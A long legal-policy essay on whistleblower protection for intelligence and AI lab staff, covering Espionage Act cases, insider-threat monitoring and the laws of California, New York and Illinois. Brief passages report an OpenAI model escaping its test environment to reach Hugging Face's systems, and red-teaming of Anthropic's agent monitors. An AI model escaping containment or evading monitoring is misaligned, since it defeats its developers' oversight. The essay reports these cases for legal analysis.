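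The committee is more convincing on the scale of the disclosure than on legal protection. Snowden could have shown that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records without disclosing military secrets, but legal protection was weaker for contractors at the time. The committee was also judging whether it would have been useful to complain to the committee itself. The intelligence committees already knew about the telephone programme and had allowed it to continue, so Snowden had little reason to expect that a complaint to them would stop it. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised.

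### The air marshal who kept his protection

Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal, an armed officer who travels on passenger flights to stop hijackings. In July 2003 the government warned air marshals of a possible al-Qaeda plot to hijack planes. Within days, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas, and a supervisor told MacLean the aim was to save money on hotels. MacLean believed the cancellations were dangerous and illegal. He called the inspector general's office, where an agent told him nothing could be done. He then told an MSNBC reporter about the cancellations. After the story appeared and members of Congress complained, the TSA reversed the decision within 24 hours.

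The TSA dismissed MacLean in 2006 after learning that he was the source. It said he had disclosed "sensitive security information", a category of unclassified information that its regulations forbade staff to reveal. MacLean did not work for an intelligence agency, so the general whistleblower law protected his call to the reporter unless the disclosure was "specifically prohibited by law".

In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that "law" here meant a statute, not a regulation. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same provision, so its choice of "law" alone was probably deliberate. The majority added that if a regulation were enough, an agency could remove its employees' protection by writing a rule against whistleblowing. The government also relied on a statute that told the TSA to issue secrecy regulations, but the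 majority reasoned that it left the TSA to decide what to prohibit. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that Congress had itself prohibited the disclosures by requiring the regulations.

The TSA had sent the cancellation message to the marshals' mobile phones without marking it as sensitive. It issued a formal order designating the message as sensitive only in August 2006, months after dismissing MacLean. An organisation that can label information as sensitive after it has been disclosed can use the label to punish disclosures that embarrass it.

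After the ruling, protection still depends on the label rather than on how dangerous the disclosure is. The Court accepted that disclosures like MacLean's might endanger the public, but left it to Congress or the President to prohibit them. If the message had been properly classified as Secret under the President's executive order, MacLean would have lost his protection, although the risk to passengers and the value of the warning would have been the same. The ruling limits who may create a label that removes protection, which is still useful because it takes the decision away from the agency whose conduct the employee is reporting. An AI lab's confidentiality policy has the same weakness as the TSA's regulation, because the lab writes it.

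Under section 793, a classification marking is important evidence but does not by itself prove that the law covers the information. Morison's jury knew that the photographs were marked Secret, but his lawyers could still call experts to testify that the Soviet Union could learn nothing new from them. Under section 798, the marking and the subject matter are enough to prove that the law covers the information.

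### The case for punishing leaks

Wilkinson's opinion in *Morison* is one of the best arguments for strict punishment. He warned that a general exemption for press leaks would let "one disgruntled employee" derail programmes that elected officials had approved. His objection applies equally to sincere employees, because it concerns who should decide whether to disclose. An employee usually sees only part of a programme and may not know which allied services, agents or later operations depend on it. She is unelected, nobody reviews her decision beforehand, and nobody can reverse it afterwards.

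The damage can also be permanent. Morison's photographs showed what an American spy satellite could see, and Wilkinson feared that such leaks would help adversaries hide from systems that should have produced intelligence for years. A later verdict would not restore the lost capability. Large leaks are worse in this respect because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of documents closely before handing them over. WikiLeaks published military reports that named Afghans who had helped American forces. At Manning's sentencing, the general who led the Pentagon's review could not identify anyone killed because of the disclosures, but he and his colleagues could hardly have known that beforehand.

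Wilkinson also doubted that judges could weigh these harms. They would need access to highly sensitive technical information and the expertise to evaluate it, and a single trial would give them only some of the relevant information. A trial over whether a leak did more good than harm could also force the government to reveal further secrets.

These arguments justify punishing bulk disclosures and disclosures of technical detail that the public does not need. They are weaker when an employee has already tried the official routes and then reveals only enough to show the wrongdoing. Wilkinson conceded that democratic accountability was not a complete answer, since voters cannot judge officials on decisions they have never heard about. He also relied on the prospect of a political firestorm to deter prosecutions of people who expose misconduct, but the Justice Department still indicted Drake.

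### Prosecutions and searches in 2025 and 2026

The government has since become more willing to pursue reporters' records. In April 2025 the Attorney General, Pam Bondi, withdrew rules that had largely prevented prosecutors from seizing such records in leak investigations. That June a court sentenced Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, to 37 months for leaking documents about Israel's plans to attack Iran, which had appeared on the messaging service Telegram. In October a grand jury indicted John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, over notes containing defence secrets that he had allegedly kept and shared with two relatives.

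On 8 January 2026 the FBI arrested Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a Pentagon contractor accused of taking classified printouts home and later passing them to Hannah Natanson of the Washington Post. Six days later agents searched Natanson's home and took her phone, watch and laptops, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026), a press freedom group's database. Magistrate Judge William Porter refused to order the immediate return of the devices but ruled that the court, not the Justice Department, would search them. He wrote that a government search would leave its "fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse", the Free Speech Center reported. He also criticised government lawyers for failing to mention the Privacy Protection Act, which restricts searches for journalists' material, in their warrant application, according to Common Dreams. On 4 May District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the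 restriction on the Justice Department, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

The search put people other than the accused contractor at risk. Natanson covered Trump's changes to the federal government, and many of her sources probably worked in civilian agencies and may have spoken to her lawfully. An unrestricted search could have identified them along with anyone who had leaked secrets.

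Prosecutors have also tried to obtain a reporter's testimony. In February 2026 a grand jury subpoena demanded evidence and notes from Matthew Cole, a freelance reporter who had written for the New York Times about a failed military operation, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Freelance reporter subpoenaed for testimony, notes in leak investigation* (2026). Cole objected in June, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump administration targets yet another journalist’s sources* reported that a court would hold a hearing on whether the government could make him identify his sources. In April prosecutors separately charged Courtney Williams, an Army veteran, with giving classified material to a journalist.

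On 23 October the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) reports allegations that he repeatedly opened intelligence reports unrelated to his work and shared information with a journalist who he knew intended to publish it. The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) describes the recipient only as an "individual" who posted secrets to an online publication. The articles were about Israel's relationship with American military and intelligence agencies. The Freedom of the Press Foundation considers that information clearly in the public interest, but under *Morison* this would not help Brinksman.

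Three days later a judge unsealed charges against James Comey, the former FBI director, over a disclosure to the New York Times in October 2016. His lawyers say that someone else spoke to the reporter and that two earlier investigations ended without charges. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026), prosecutors filed the charges without a grand jury's approval on 5 October 2026, ten years to the day after the alleged disclosure. The law gives prosecutors ten years to obtain an indictment from a grand jury, so the defence has a serious argument that the charges came too late.

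Comey had been Trump's political opponent for years. The case shows how much depends on prosecutors' restraint when a law covers as many disclosures as the Espionage Act does. It does not show that the Justice Department chose every leak defendant for political reasons, and some of the others allegedly did what the Act plainly forbids.

### Should there be a public-interest defence?

Press freedom groups want Congress to narrow the Espionage Act. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Espionage Act*, published after the Comey and Brinksman charges, calls for an end to the Act and asks readers to support reform. In 2014, Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, proposed a more limited change. Defendants would have a defence if they reasonably believed they were exposing a serious violation or failure, took care to avoid substantial harm, and used a channel likely to inform the public. This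 defence would distinguish selective disclosures from bulk ones, but a jury would still have to judge harms that the government might be unable to explain in open court.

Canada has a narrower defence for intelligence staff who are bound to secrecy. The defendant must have acted to reveal a crime by someone carrying out government duties, and the public interest in disclosure must outweigh the interest in secrecy. The defendant must also have first reported the matter to a senior official and then to an independent review body, and received no response from either within a reasonable time. These steps are not required if the disclosure was necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

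This approach answers part of Wilkinson's objection, because someone else gets a chance to act before the employee decides alone. It also gives officials a reason to answer complaints promptly. It would probably not have protected Drake's disclosures about waste, since waste is not usually a crime and the inspector general did respond, though in a secret report. The employee who waited 241 days for Gabbard's security instructions would have had a stronger argument than Drake that officials failed to respond in time.

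## How controls against leaks can catch lawful reports

Prosecutors can act only after a secret is out, so intelligence agencies and AI labs also try to prevent leaks. They limit which employees can see a secret, monitor what employees do on their computers, and investigate when something appears to have leaked. These controls are meant to catch spies, thieves and leakers, but an employee making a lawful report can look like one of them because she also reads files about a problem, copies a page or two and writes to someone outside her team.

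### Limiting who sees what

Chelsea Manning could copy so many documents in 2010 because an Army analyst's account gave access to far more than one analyst needed. If each account opens only the files for one project, a spy who recruits one employee can get only that project's files.

AI labs have adopted the same idea. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers a lab could expect to stop. Level 1 should defeat amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The report recommends that labs give fewer people access to model weights and set up programmes against insider threats.

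Companies took up parts of this scheme the following year. In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended protection in line with RAND's levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model could do. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that two people had to authorise access to the weights of its most capable model, and that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. Anthropic aimed these measures mainly at skilled non-state attackers. Its policy at the time did not cover sophisticated insiders.

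The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI also used "information tenting", under which staff working on a new model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. OpenAI had tightened its security after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models by training on their outputs.

Locking up the weights hinders safety reporting very little, because few reports need to include them, but restricting knowledge of a project does more harm by reducing the number of people who could notice a hazard.

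Suppose each person who works with a model has a 5% chance of recognising a dangerous flaw in it. With 40 people, the chance that at least one notices is about 87%, and the chance that at least two notice and can corroborate each other is about 60%. If the lab limits the project to six people, those figures fall to 26% and 3%. Real colleagues talk to each other, so their chances are not independent, and six carefully chosen experts may do better than 5% each. Still, shrinking the group reduces the chance of corroboration by a much larger proportion than the chance of detection.

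Investigators want corroboration, and the ICIG has recently turned down complaints that lacked it. Strict access limits increase the number of honest employees who can't provide it.

Anonymity also gives little protection when the group is small. If 300 people know that the interception device jams ambulance radios, a manager who hears of an anonymous complaint has 300 possible authors to consider. If seven people know, and only one has objected in meetings, the manager can guess who complained without investigating.

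Outsiders could judge these risks more easily if they knew how small the groups were. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that labs disclose roughly how many employees can use internal models, how senior those employees are, and what tiers of access exist. They would have labs publish only summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. That seems right for access figures too, since publishing a small project's headcount would help anyone trying to identify its members.

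A lab can also bring an outsider into the group. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An outside evaluator can provide some of the missing scrutiny, but only of the systems the lab chooses to show.

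### Monitoring devices and messages

President Obama signed *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011), the government's main order on insider threats, in October 2011, the year after Manning's disclosures. It required every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to run a programme for detecting and preventing insider threats. It also created a task force, led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to write binding minimum standards.

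A national policy followed in November 2012. Its text, in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), tells agencies to monitor what people do on classified networks and combine the results with information from their security, counterintelligence and personnel offices.

According to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), monitoring software on classified networks must be able to record keystrokes, capture the full content of emails and chats, take screenshots, copy files and alert analysts when a user's activity matches a preset pattern. Some agencies can watch a user's screen in near real time.

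The task force considers personnel records such as performance evaluations, disciplinary statements, mental health records and equal opportunity complaints useful, partly because they reveal "unmet employee expectations". These records may well help to identify someone whom a foreign service could recruit. But an employee who has suffered reprisal for reporting wrongdoing will probably have a bad appraisal, a warning and a complaint on file, so the reprisal itself can make her look like a threat.

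The 2011 order contains a safeguard for whistleblowers. Under section 7(e), insider threat programmes "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that the ICWPA and similar laws protect. The word "seek" weakens this safeguard, because software that records every email will also record emails to an inspector general, and the agency can truthfully say it was not looking for them. The order also creates no right that an employee could enforce in court.

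### The CIA and the whistleblower emails

In March 2014, CIA security staff told Charles McCullough, then the Intelligence Community Inspector General, that routine counterintelligence monitoring of government computers had led them to emails between his office and congressional staff. Daniel Meyer, the official who wrote to Congress, was responsible for protecting whistleblowers across the intelligence agencies.

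McCullough notified the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees on 28 March and sent a clarification three days later. *Falsehood shames Clapper, Brennan and pledge to protect whistleblowers*, an opinion article in The Hill, quotes both notices. Most of the emails concerned "pending and developing whistleblower complaints". CIA security staff compiled a report with excerpts, which went to the agency's heads of security and counterintelligence. Someone then briefed the CIA director's deputy and chief of staff orally.

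Unnamed sources quoted in The National Memo's *After CIA Gets Secret Whistleblower Email, Congress Worries About More Spying* said the CIA's inspector general had obtained an email from Meyer to Senator Chuck Grassley's office and raised it with McCullough.

McCullough called the monitoring "lawful and justified" for counterintelligence but was concerned about its "chilling effect" on whistleblowing, according to an opinion article in Just Security. The article argues that the monitoring was probably illegal under a law that cuts off the salary of officials who prevent federal employees from contacting Congress. This argument is weak because the version of the law it cites took effect nine months after the notices, and the law punishes officials for blocking contact with Congress, whereas the CIA had read the messages.

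The public learned the details only in November 2018. Grassley had asked for the notices to be declassified in April 2014 and again in 2017. In a third request, Grassley (2018) pointed out that the rules gave the ICIG's office one year to decide, and that the notices did not appear to reveal any intelligence sources or methods. Michael Atkinson, the new ICIG, released them less than three weeks later. Their quick release makes it hard to believe that national security had required four years of secrecy. While the notices stayed classified, employees who wrote to the ICIG's office could not learn from them that the CIA had read such messages.

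### What safeguards followed

In a June 2014 letter, Senators Wyden and Grassley (2014) urged James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, to make sure that the new monitoring still let staff report waste, fraud and abuse, anonymously if they chose.

Clapper answered in July that there was "no intention" to report protected disclosures to agency leaders if monitoring staff came across them under an insider threat programme. The article in The Hill calls this a falsehood, because CIA managers had received such a report four months earlier. That goes slightly too far, since Clapper was describing an intention, and he might have regarded the counterintelligence monitoring that collected the CIA emails as separate. But McCullough had sent him a copy of the notice, so he knew the risk was real and did not mention it when he reassured the senators.

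He also told them that some safeguards were still under development. A joint statement from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office welcomed his answer but called for a confidential channel for disclosures and for procedures to protect messages that monitoring collected by accident.

When Atkinson released the notices, he promised to work with Congress and other inspectors general to keep whistleblowers' messages confidential during monitoring. *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community Delivers Declassified Congressional Notifications* (2018) records the promise but sets out no procedure for carrying it out.

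Under the task force's more specific 2024 guide, agencies must consult lawyers and civil liberties officials when developing their programmes, so that the work complies with whistleblower protections. The guide also describes optional good practices, such as having people outside the programme check what its analysts look at and deleting sensitive material after a fixed period unless someone has linked it to a threat. Many agencies teach their staff not to use the programmes to retaliate against whistleblowers.

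One practice in the guide, however, could weaken confidentiality for employees who complain. Every agency needs a written procedure for insider threat staff to request especially sensitive records, including an inspector general's. Some agencies let a more senior official make the final decision if the inspector general refuses. That may be sensible when an inspector general holds evidence of espionage. But an employee who complains in confidence relies on the inspector general to keep her name from the rest of the agency, and the inspector general cannot guarantee that under such a rule.

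Public evidence does not show how often monitoring catches lawful reports, and recent allegations suggest the issue is far from settled. In a July 2025 letter published by Rep. Lofgren's office (2025), members of Congress asked the acting ICIG about reports that the Director's Initiatives Group, a team set up by Tulsi Gabbard, was seeking emails and chat logs from several intelligence agencies. The group reportedly wanted to use AI to search them for employees opposed to the administration's agenda. Marcus wrote in The Independent that the group had not yet succeeded, and quoted a source's warning that the collection would be a "treasure trove" for foreign spies.

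Members of the same group later said they had been monitored themselves. James Erdman, a CIA officer, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that the CIA had illegally monitored the group's computers, phones and contact with whistleblowers. Grassley (2026) asked the ICIG, Christopher Fox, to review the claim, which remains unproven. According to NTD's *ODNI Says It’s Investigating Allegations CIA Spied on Gabbard Task Force*, a CIA spokeswoman said that Erdman was not a whistleblower and called the hearing "dishonest political theater", but the agency did not answer a question about the alleged spying.

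AI lab employees have even less protection from monitoring than intelligence staff, whose protection under section 7(e) is weak. The order containing that section does not bind private companies, and American employers may generally monitor the devices they own. Labs also have another reason to keep records, because they need to monitor their own AI models. Charnock and colleagues include logs of interactions with internal models among the safeguards a lab might use. Such logs can help catch a model that misbehaves, but they also record what employees asked it. A lab whose staff do most of their work through AI agents may therefore know a great deal about which employees have concerns and what those concerns are.

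### Investigating suspected leaks

An investigation can stop an ongoing leak and establish what the organisation has lost. Investigators usually start with the people who had access to the information and look for signs that one of them passed it on. A safety reporter is likely to be among them, since she had to see the evidence to report it, and her earlier objections may give her an apparent motive. She may also never learn what led investigators to her. How they found Thomas Drake, for example, is still disputed.

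Large investigations put many innocent people under suspicion. In September 2026, Loving (2026) reported in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* on a hunt for people who had leaked to journalists. The Joint Staff supports the most senior officers in the US military. A polygraph records physical reactions, such as changes in breathing and pulse, while a person answers questions. O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years at the CIA, warns in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that the tests can seem more certain than they are.

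A calculation supports the warning. If one of the 50 people is the leaker, and the test flags 90% of leakers and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it will probably flag the leaker and about five innocent people. Both rates are generous to the test, yet a person who fails has only about a one in six chance of being the leaker. If investigators then look more closely at people who have complained before, a lawful reporter who fails is in a worse position than the other innocent people who were flagged.

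Polygraphs may also deter staff even when they identify nobody. Schneid (2026), in *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed*, argues that the tests show how far the Defense Department will go to stop unauthorised disclosures. Staff who have seen 50 colleagues tested may also hesitate to make authorised disclosures. A broad question, such as whether the employee has discussed a programme with anyone outside the department, would also cover a lawful conversation with a congressional committee.

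Outside oversight of leak investigations can fail too. The Intercept (2025) reported that Gabbard had started a leak investigation, prompted at least partly by stories that undermined the administration's case for its immigration policy. A member of the Senate Intelligence Committee said Gabbard had failed to notify Congress and might have broken the law.

AI companies have disclosed some dismissals over leaks but little about how they find a leak's source. Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information and expected to dismiss more. In early 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to internal documents and staff messages, to suggest who might have given information to the press. The report relied on an unnamed source, so this use is unconfirmed.

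Such a tool could quickly compare a news story with internal documents and rank the people who wrote or read the closest matches, but its results would be easy to misread. If the story were about a safety problem, the closest match might well be the memo in which an employee reported that problem to her managers. She would rank high whether or not she had spoken to a reporter, while a colleague who heard about the problem in conversation and called the newspaper might not appear at all.

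Companies also decide whether to treat a dispute as a matter of security. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that grades AI companies on safety, noted that Google often presented high-profile dismissals of employees who had raised ethical or scientific objections as security or academic disputes. Some of those employees may have broken security rules. The institute also describes how xAI insiders gave Business Insider internal messages in July 2025 about a project that asked more than 200 employees to film their faces to train the company's AI. The insiders were worried about how xAI would use their images. An investigator who asked only who had shared confidential messages would treat them the same way as someone selling training methods to a competitor. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 also raised the question of how to tell such cases apart.

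### The case for strict controls

Insiders have done serious damage to organisations that had already tightened their defences. In 2017, years after the 2011 order, WikiLeaks began publishing secret CIA hacking tools. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA and NSA employee, of the theft in 2022, according to SecurityWeek. AI companies face the same danger. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. Ding had spent about a year copying confidential files on Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account while working with companies in China. Google discovered most of the copying only months after it had ended.

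These cases support close monitoring of bulk copying and strict limits on access to the most valuable files. A competitor that obtains a lab's training methods can save years of research. A state that steals the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards, so a lab with weak security is also failing at safety. People who worry about the dangers of AI should therefore want labs to prevent theft, even if employees lose some privacy.

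Security staff also have a good reason not to exempt all whistleblowers' messages from monitoring. If monitoring skipped every email that appeared to go to an inspector general, a spy could exploit the gap. Agencies probably have to accept that their systems will sometimes collect lawful reports.

But this argument applies only to collecting the emails. In 2014 the CIA's analysts could have stopped reading once they saw that the emails were about whistleblower complaints, or passed them to McCullough without telling anyone else. Instead they wrote a report for their managers, and nobody has publicly explained how that helped catch a spy. Proposals to separate leak investigators from the people who receive safety reports address what happens after collection, where the security case is much weaker.

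## What AI employees may lawfully disclose, and to whom

A lab can usually fire an employee who sends a safety report to an outsider, unless a law forbids it. Congress has passed no whistleblower law for AI employees, so their protection depends mainly on where they work and whether the danger they report breaks a rule.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case that is useful for comparing the laws. A lab's routine safety test shows that its new model, once a user bypasses its safeguards, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to match its rivals, the lab adds safeguards that its staff think attackers can easily evade, and it misrepresents the test results in public.

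Suppose an engineer who saw the results wants to report them. She maintains the lab's training software in San Francisco, and safety is not part of her job.

### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5* (2026), the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. Information about even a serious danger doesn't qualify if the danger doesn't violate a law or rule.

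An AI lab employee may report a violation to any government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. She does not have to tell the lab before reporting to the government. These recipients do not include reporters or external evaluators such as METR.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, quotes two further rules that matter to safety researchers. The section protects employees even if finding such problems is part of their job, and it forbids an employer to punish someone because the employer believes that person may make a disclosure.

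An employer that breaks the section owes damages and a $10,000 civil penalty, and since 2020 employees who win have also been able to recover their lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Seyfarth's guide *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022). The employer may also have to reinstate the employee, according to a workplace notice from CSUSB, a California state university. The burden of proof also favours employees. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, whereas an intelligence employee who loses her clearance faces a much harder test.

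The engineer would have difficulty saying which law the lab broke. In 2025, Bullock and Arnold considered it highly uncertain whether the lab's conduct in their example was illegal.

### What SB 53 made illegal

California has since enacted SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. No frontier AI developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

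These duties widen what section 1102.5 covers, because breaking them violates a state statute. If the lab skipped a test that its framework promised, any of its California employees, including the engineer, could report that to the government. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for staff who do not qualify for its own whistleblower protections.

However, the lab writes the promises in its framework. SB 53 lists ten subjects that the framework must address, including how the lab decides that a model is dangerous, but the lab chooses the thresholds. If a lab commits to a particular test and doesn't run it, its staff have something definite to report, but they have much less if it only said it would "consider appropriate testing".

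In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in a complaint that OpenAI employees filed in July 2024 under securities law. The employees alleged that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to meet its public safety commitments. Staff at a company that had made no such commitments could not have made that allegation.

### When the danger breaks no law

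SB 53 does protect some reports of lawful dangers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's work creates a catastrophic risk, and that this risk puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the lab's work will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

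- Giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- Evading the control of its developer or user.

Bullock and Arnold's example probably fails this test. The damage, tens of millions of dollars, is far below $1 billion, so the engineer would have to argue that the attacks could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, perhaps by cutting power to hospitals. Even then, a hacker who directs the model throughout is providing human oversight, and expert help counts only when it concerns the listed weapons. A model that makes hackers far more dangerous can therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage results.

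The same limits affect her argument that the lab lied about its tests. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a false statement about a smaller danger might not violate it. Her best argument might instead be that the lab broke a promise in its framework.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. Under SB 53, the escape would count as evading control, but the employee would also have needed reason to expect a disaster large enough to meet the law's threshold.

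A high threshold makes sense for deciding which risks a lab must write reports about, since the lab then doesn't have to document every flaw. It makes less sense as a condition for protecting employees, because an employee who has found a hazard often can't tell whether it would injure 20 people or 200, and the person best able to judge may be the official she is afraid to call.

### Who may use SB 53, and how

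The protection for disclosing dangers that break no law covers only a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These are mainly events in which a model or stolen model weights cause harm, or a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The engineer's job does not include this responsibility, so she could not use this protection even if she expected thousands of deaths.

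Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection. Section 1102.5 protects all employees who report broken rules, so "illusion" is too strong for those cases. But it fairly describes how little protection an engineer gains when the danger they report is legal.

A covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though SB 53 makes that office responsible for receiving reports of critical safety incidents. Because the office is a government agency, section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a broken rule to it, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

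SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports to the Attorney General from public records requests. The Attorney General must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before passing a report to the legislature, the Governor or other agencies. From January 2027, the Attorney General must also publish a yearly summary of the reports without names. SB 53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to respond, whereas the Intelligence Community Inspector General has 14 days to assess an urgent concern.

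Large labs must also provide a way for covered employees to report anonymously inside the company. The lab must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation, so the system has to carry messages in both directions without revealing her name. At least once a quarter, the lab must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report.

The exception does not cover the accused person's subordinates, who may be running the investigation, and SB 53 does not require the lab to fix the problems the investigation finds. The channel still improves on a system in which a complaint can go no further than one manager, because the board will find it harder to claim later that nobody told it.

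Covered employees also get faster help from the courts. A judge must grant a suitable temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe the lab broke the rules, and must consider whether the dismissal will frighten other staff. The judge cannot suspend the order just because the lab appeals. For someone whose shares vest monthly, an order within weeks could be worth more than a large award years later.

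SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer, so a secrecy clause in a defence or intelligence contract might override the state's protection. An employee in that position would have to rely on the federal rules for contractors' staff, which have their own list of permitted recipients.

### New York

New York's general law requires much less of an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* (2025) reproduces the version in force since January 2022. The employee must reasonably believe that her employer's conduct either breaks a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Section 740 sets no minimum number of victims and applies whatever her job title.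 It also covers former employees and individual contractors. If the engineer worked in the lab's New York office, a model that could cripple a city's power supply would very probably qualify as such a danger.

She could report to a supervisor or to a "public body", which includes Congress, state legislatures, courts, police, government agencies, and any of their members or employees. She could therefore write to her own representative, which an NSA analyst might not be allowed to do. Reporters and private evaluators are again not on the list.

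New York restricts the route instead. Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She may skip this step in any of these situations:

- The danger to the public is imminent and serious.
- She reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy evidence or conceal the problem.
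- The conduct could endanger a child's welfare.
- She reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm.
- She reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct it.

The last exception applies to the hypothetical lab because its managers saw the test results and carried on. In a less obvious case, the rule gives the lab a chance to fix a flaw before more people learn about it, which also helps security. But the employee reveals herself to the people most able to punish her, and the statute doesn't define how long a "reasonable opportunity" lasts.

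Section 740 also protects an employee who objects to dangerous conduct or refuses to take part in it. A researcher in New York could refuse to sign off on a release that she reasonably believed to be dangerous. California's right to refuse covers only activity that would break a law or rule, according to the CSUSB notice.

An employee has two years to sue and may ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement or pay in its place, lost wages and "other remuneration", lawyers' fees, a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the violation was willful, malicious or wanton. A lawyer could argue that "other remuneration" includes shares the employee lost. But the court may order the employee to pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

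New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally prohibited retaliation against employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to their AI lab or the state's Attorney General. The legislature removed that section in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

Section 740 makes up for part of the loss. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves rights under other laws intact, so from January 2027 a New York employee who reports a breach of the RAISE Act will be reporting a violation of law under section 740. The new office that receives incident reports is part of a state department, so it counts as a public body, and it must accept reports from members of the public as well as from labs. New York staff still lack California's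 anonymous internal channel and explicit protection for subcontractors and officers.

### Illinois

The whistleblower rules in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely follow California's. They use the same definitions of covered employee and catastrophic risk, and require the same anonymous channel with monthly updates. They also add the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients, filling the gap in California's list. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that these rules apply from 1 January 2027, a year before the Act's duties on safety frameworks and audits.

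The three states' AI laws protect employees differently, although the law firm describes the laws as substantially harmonised. Illinois left out California's provisions on burden of proof, lawyers' fees and temporary orders. Its Act also creates no private right to sue and does not list retaliation among the offences that carry a civil penalty. An employee dismissed in breach of the Act would have to use another law to get her job back.

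SB 315 leaves Illinois's general Whistleblower Act in place. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill amended the Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of violations of the new AI law. Since January 2025 the Act has also covered good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it allows employees to sue. Illinois's protections are therefore closer to New York's than the text of its AI law suggests.

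The Act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts from public records requests "any covered employee report made under Section 30", but Section 30 concerns other legal duties, and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably apply the exemption as the legislature intended, but an employee deciding whether to send secrets to the state should not have to rely on that.

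### Handing over a trade secret

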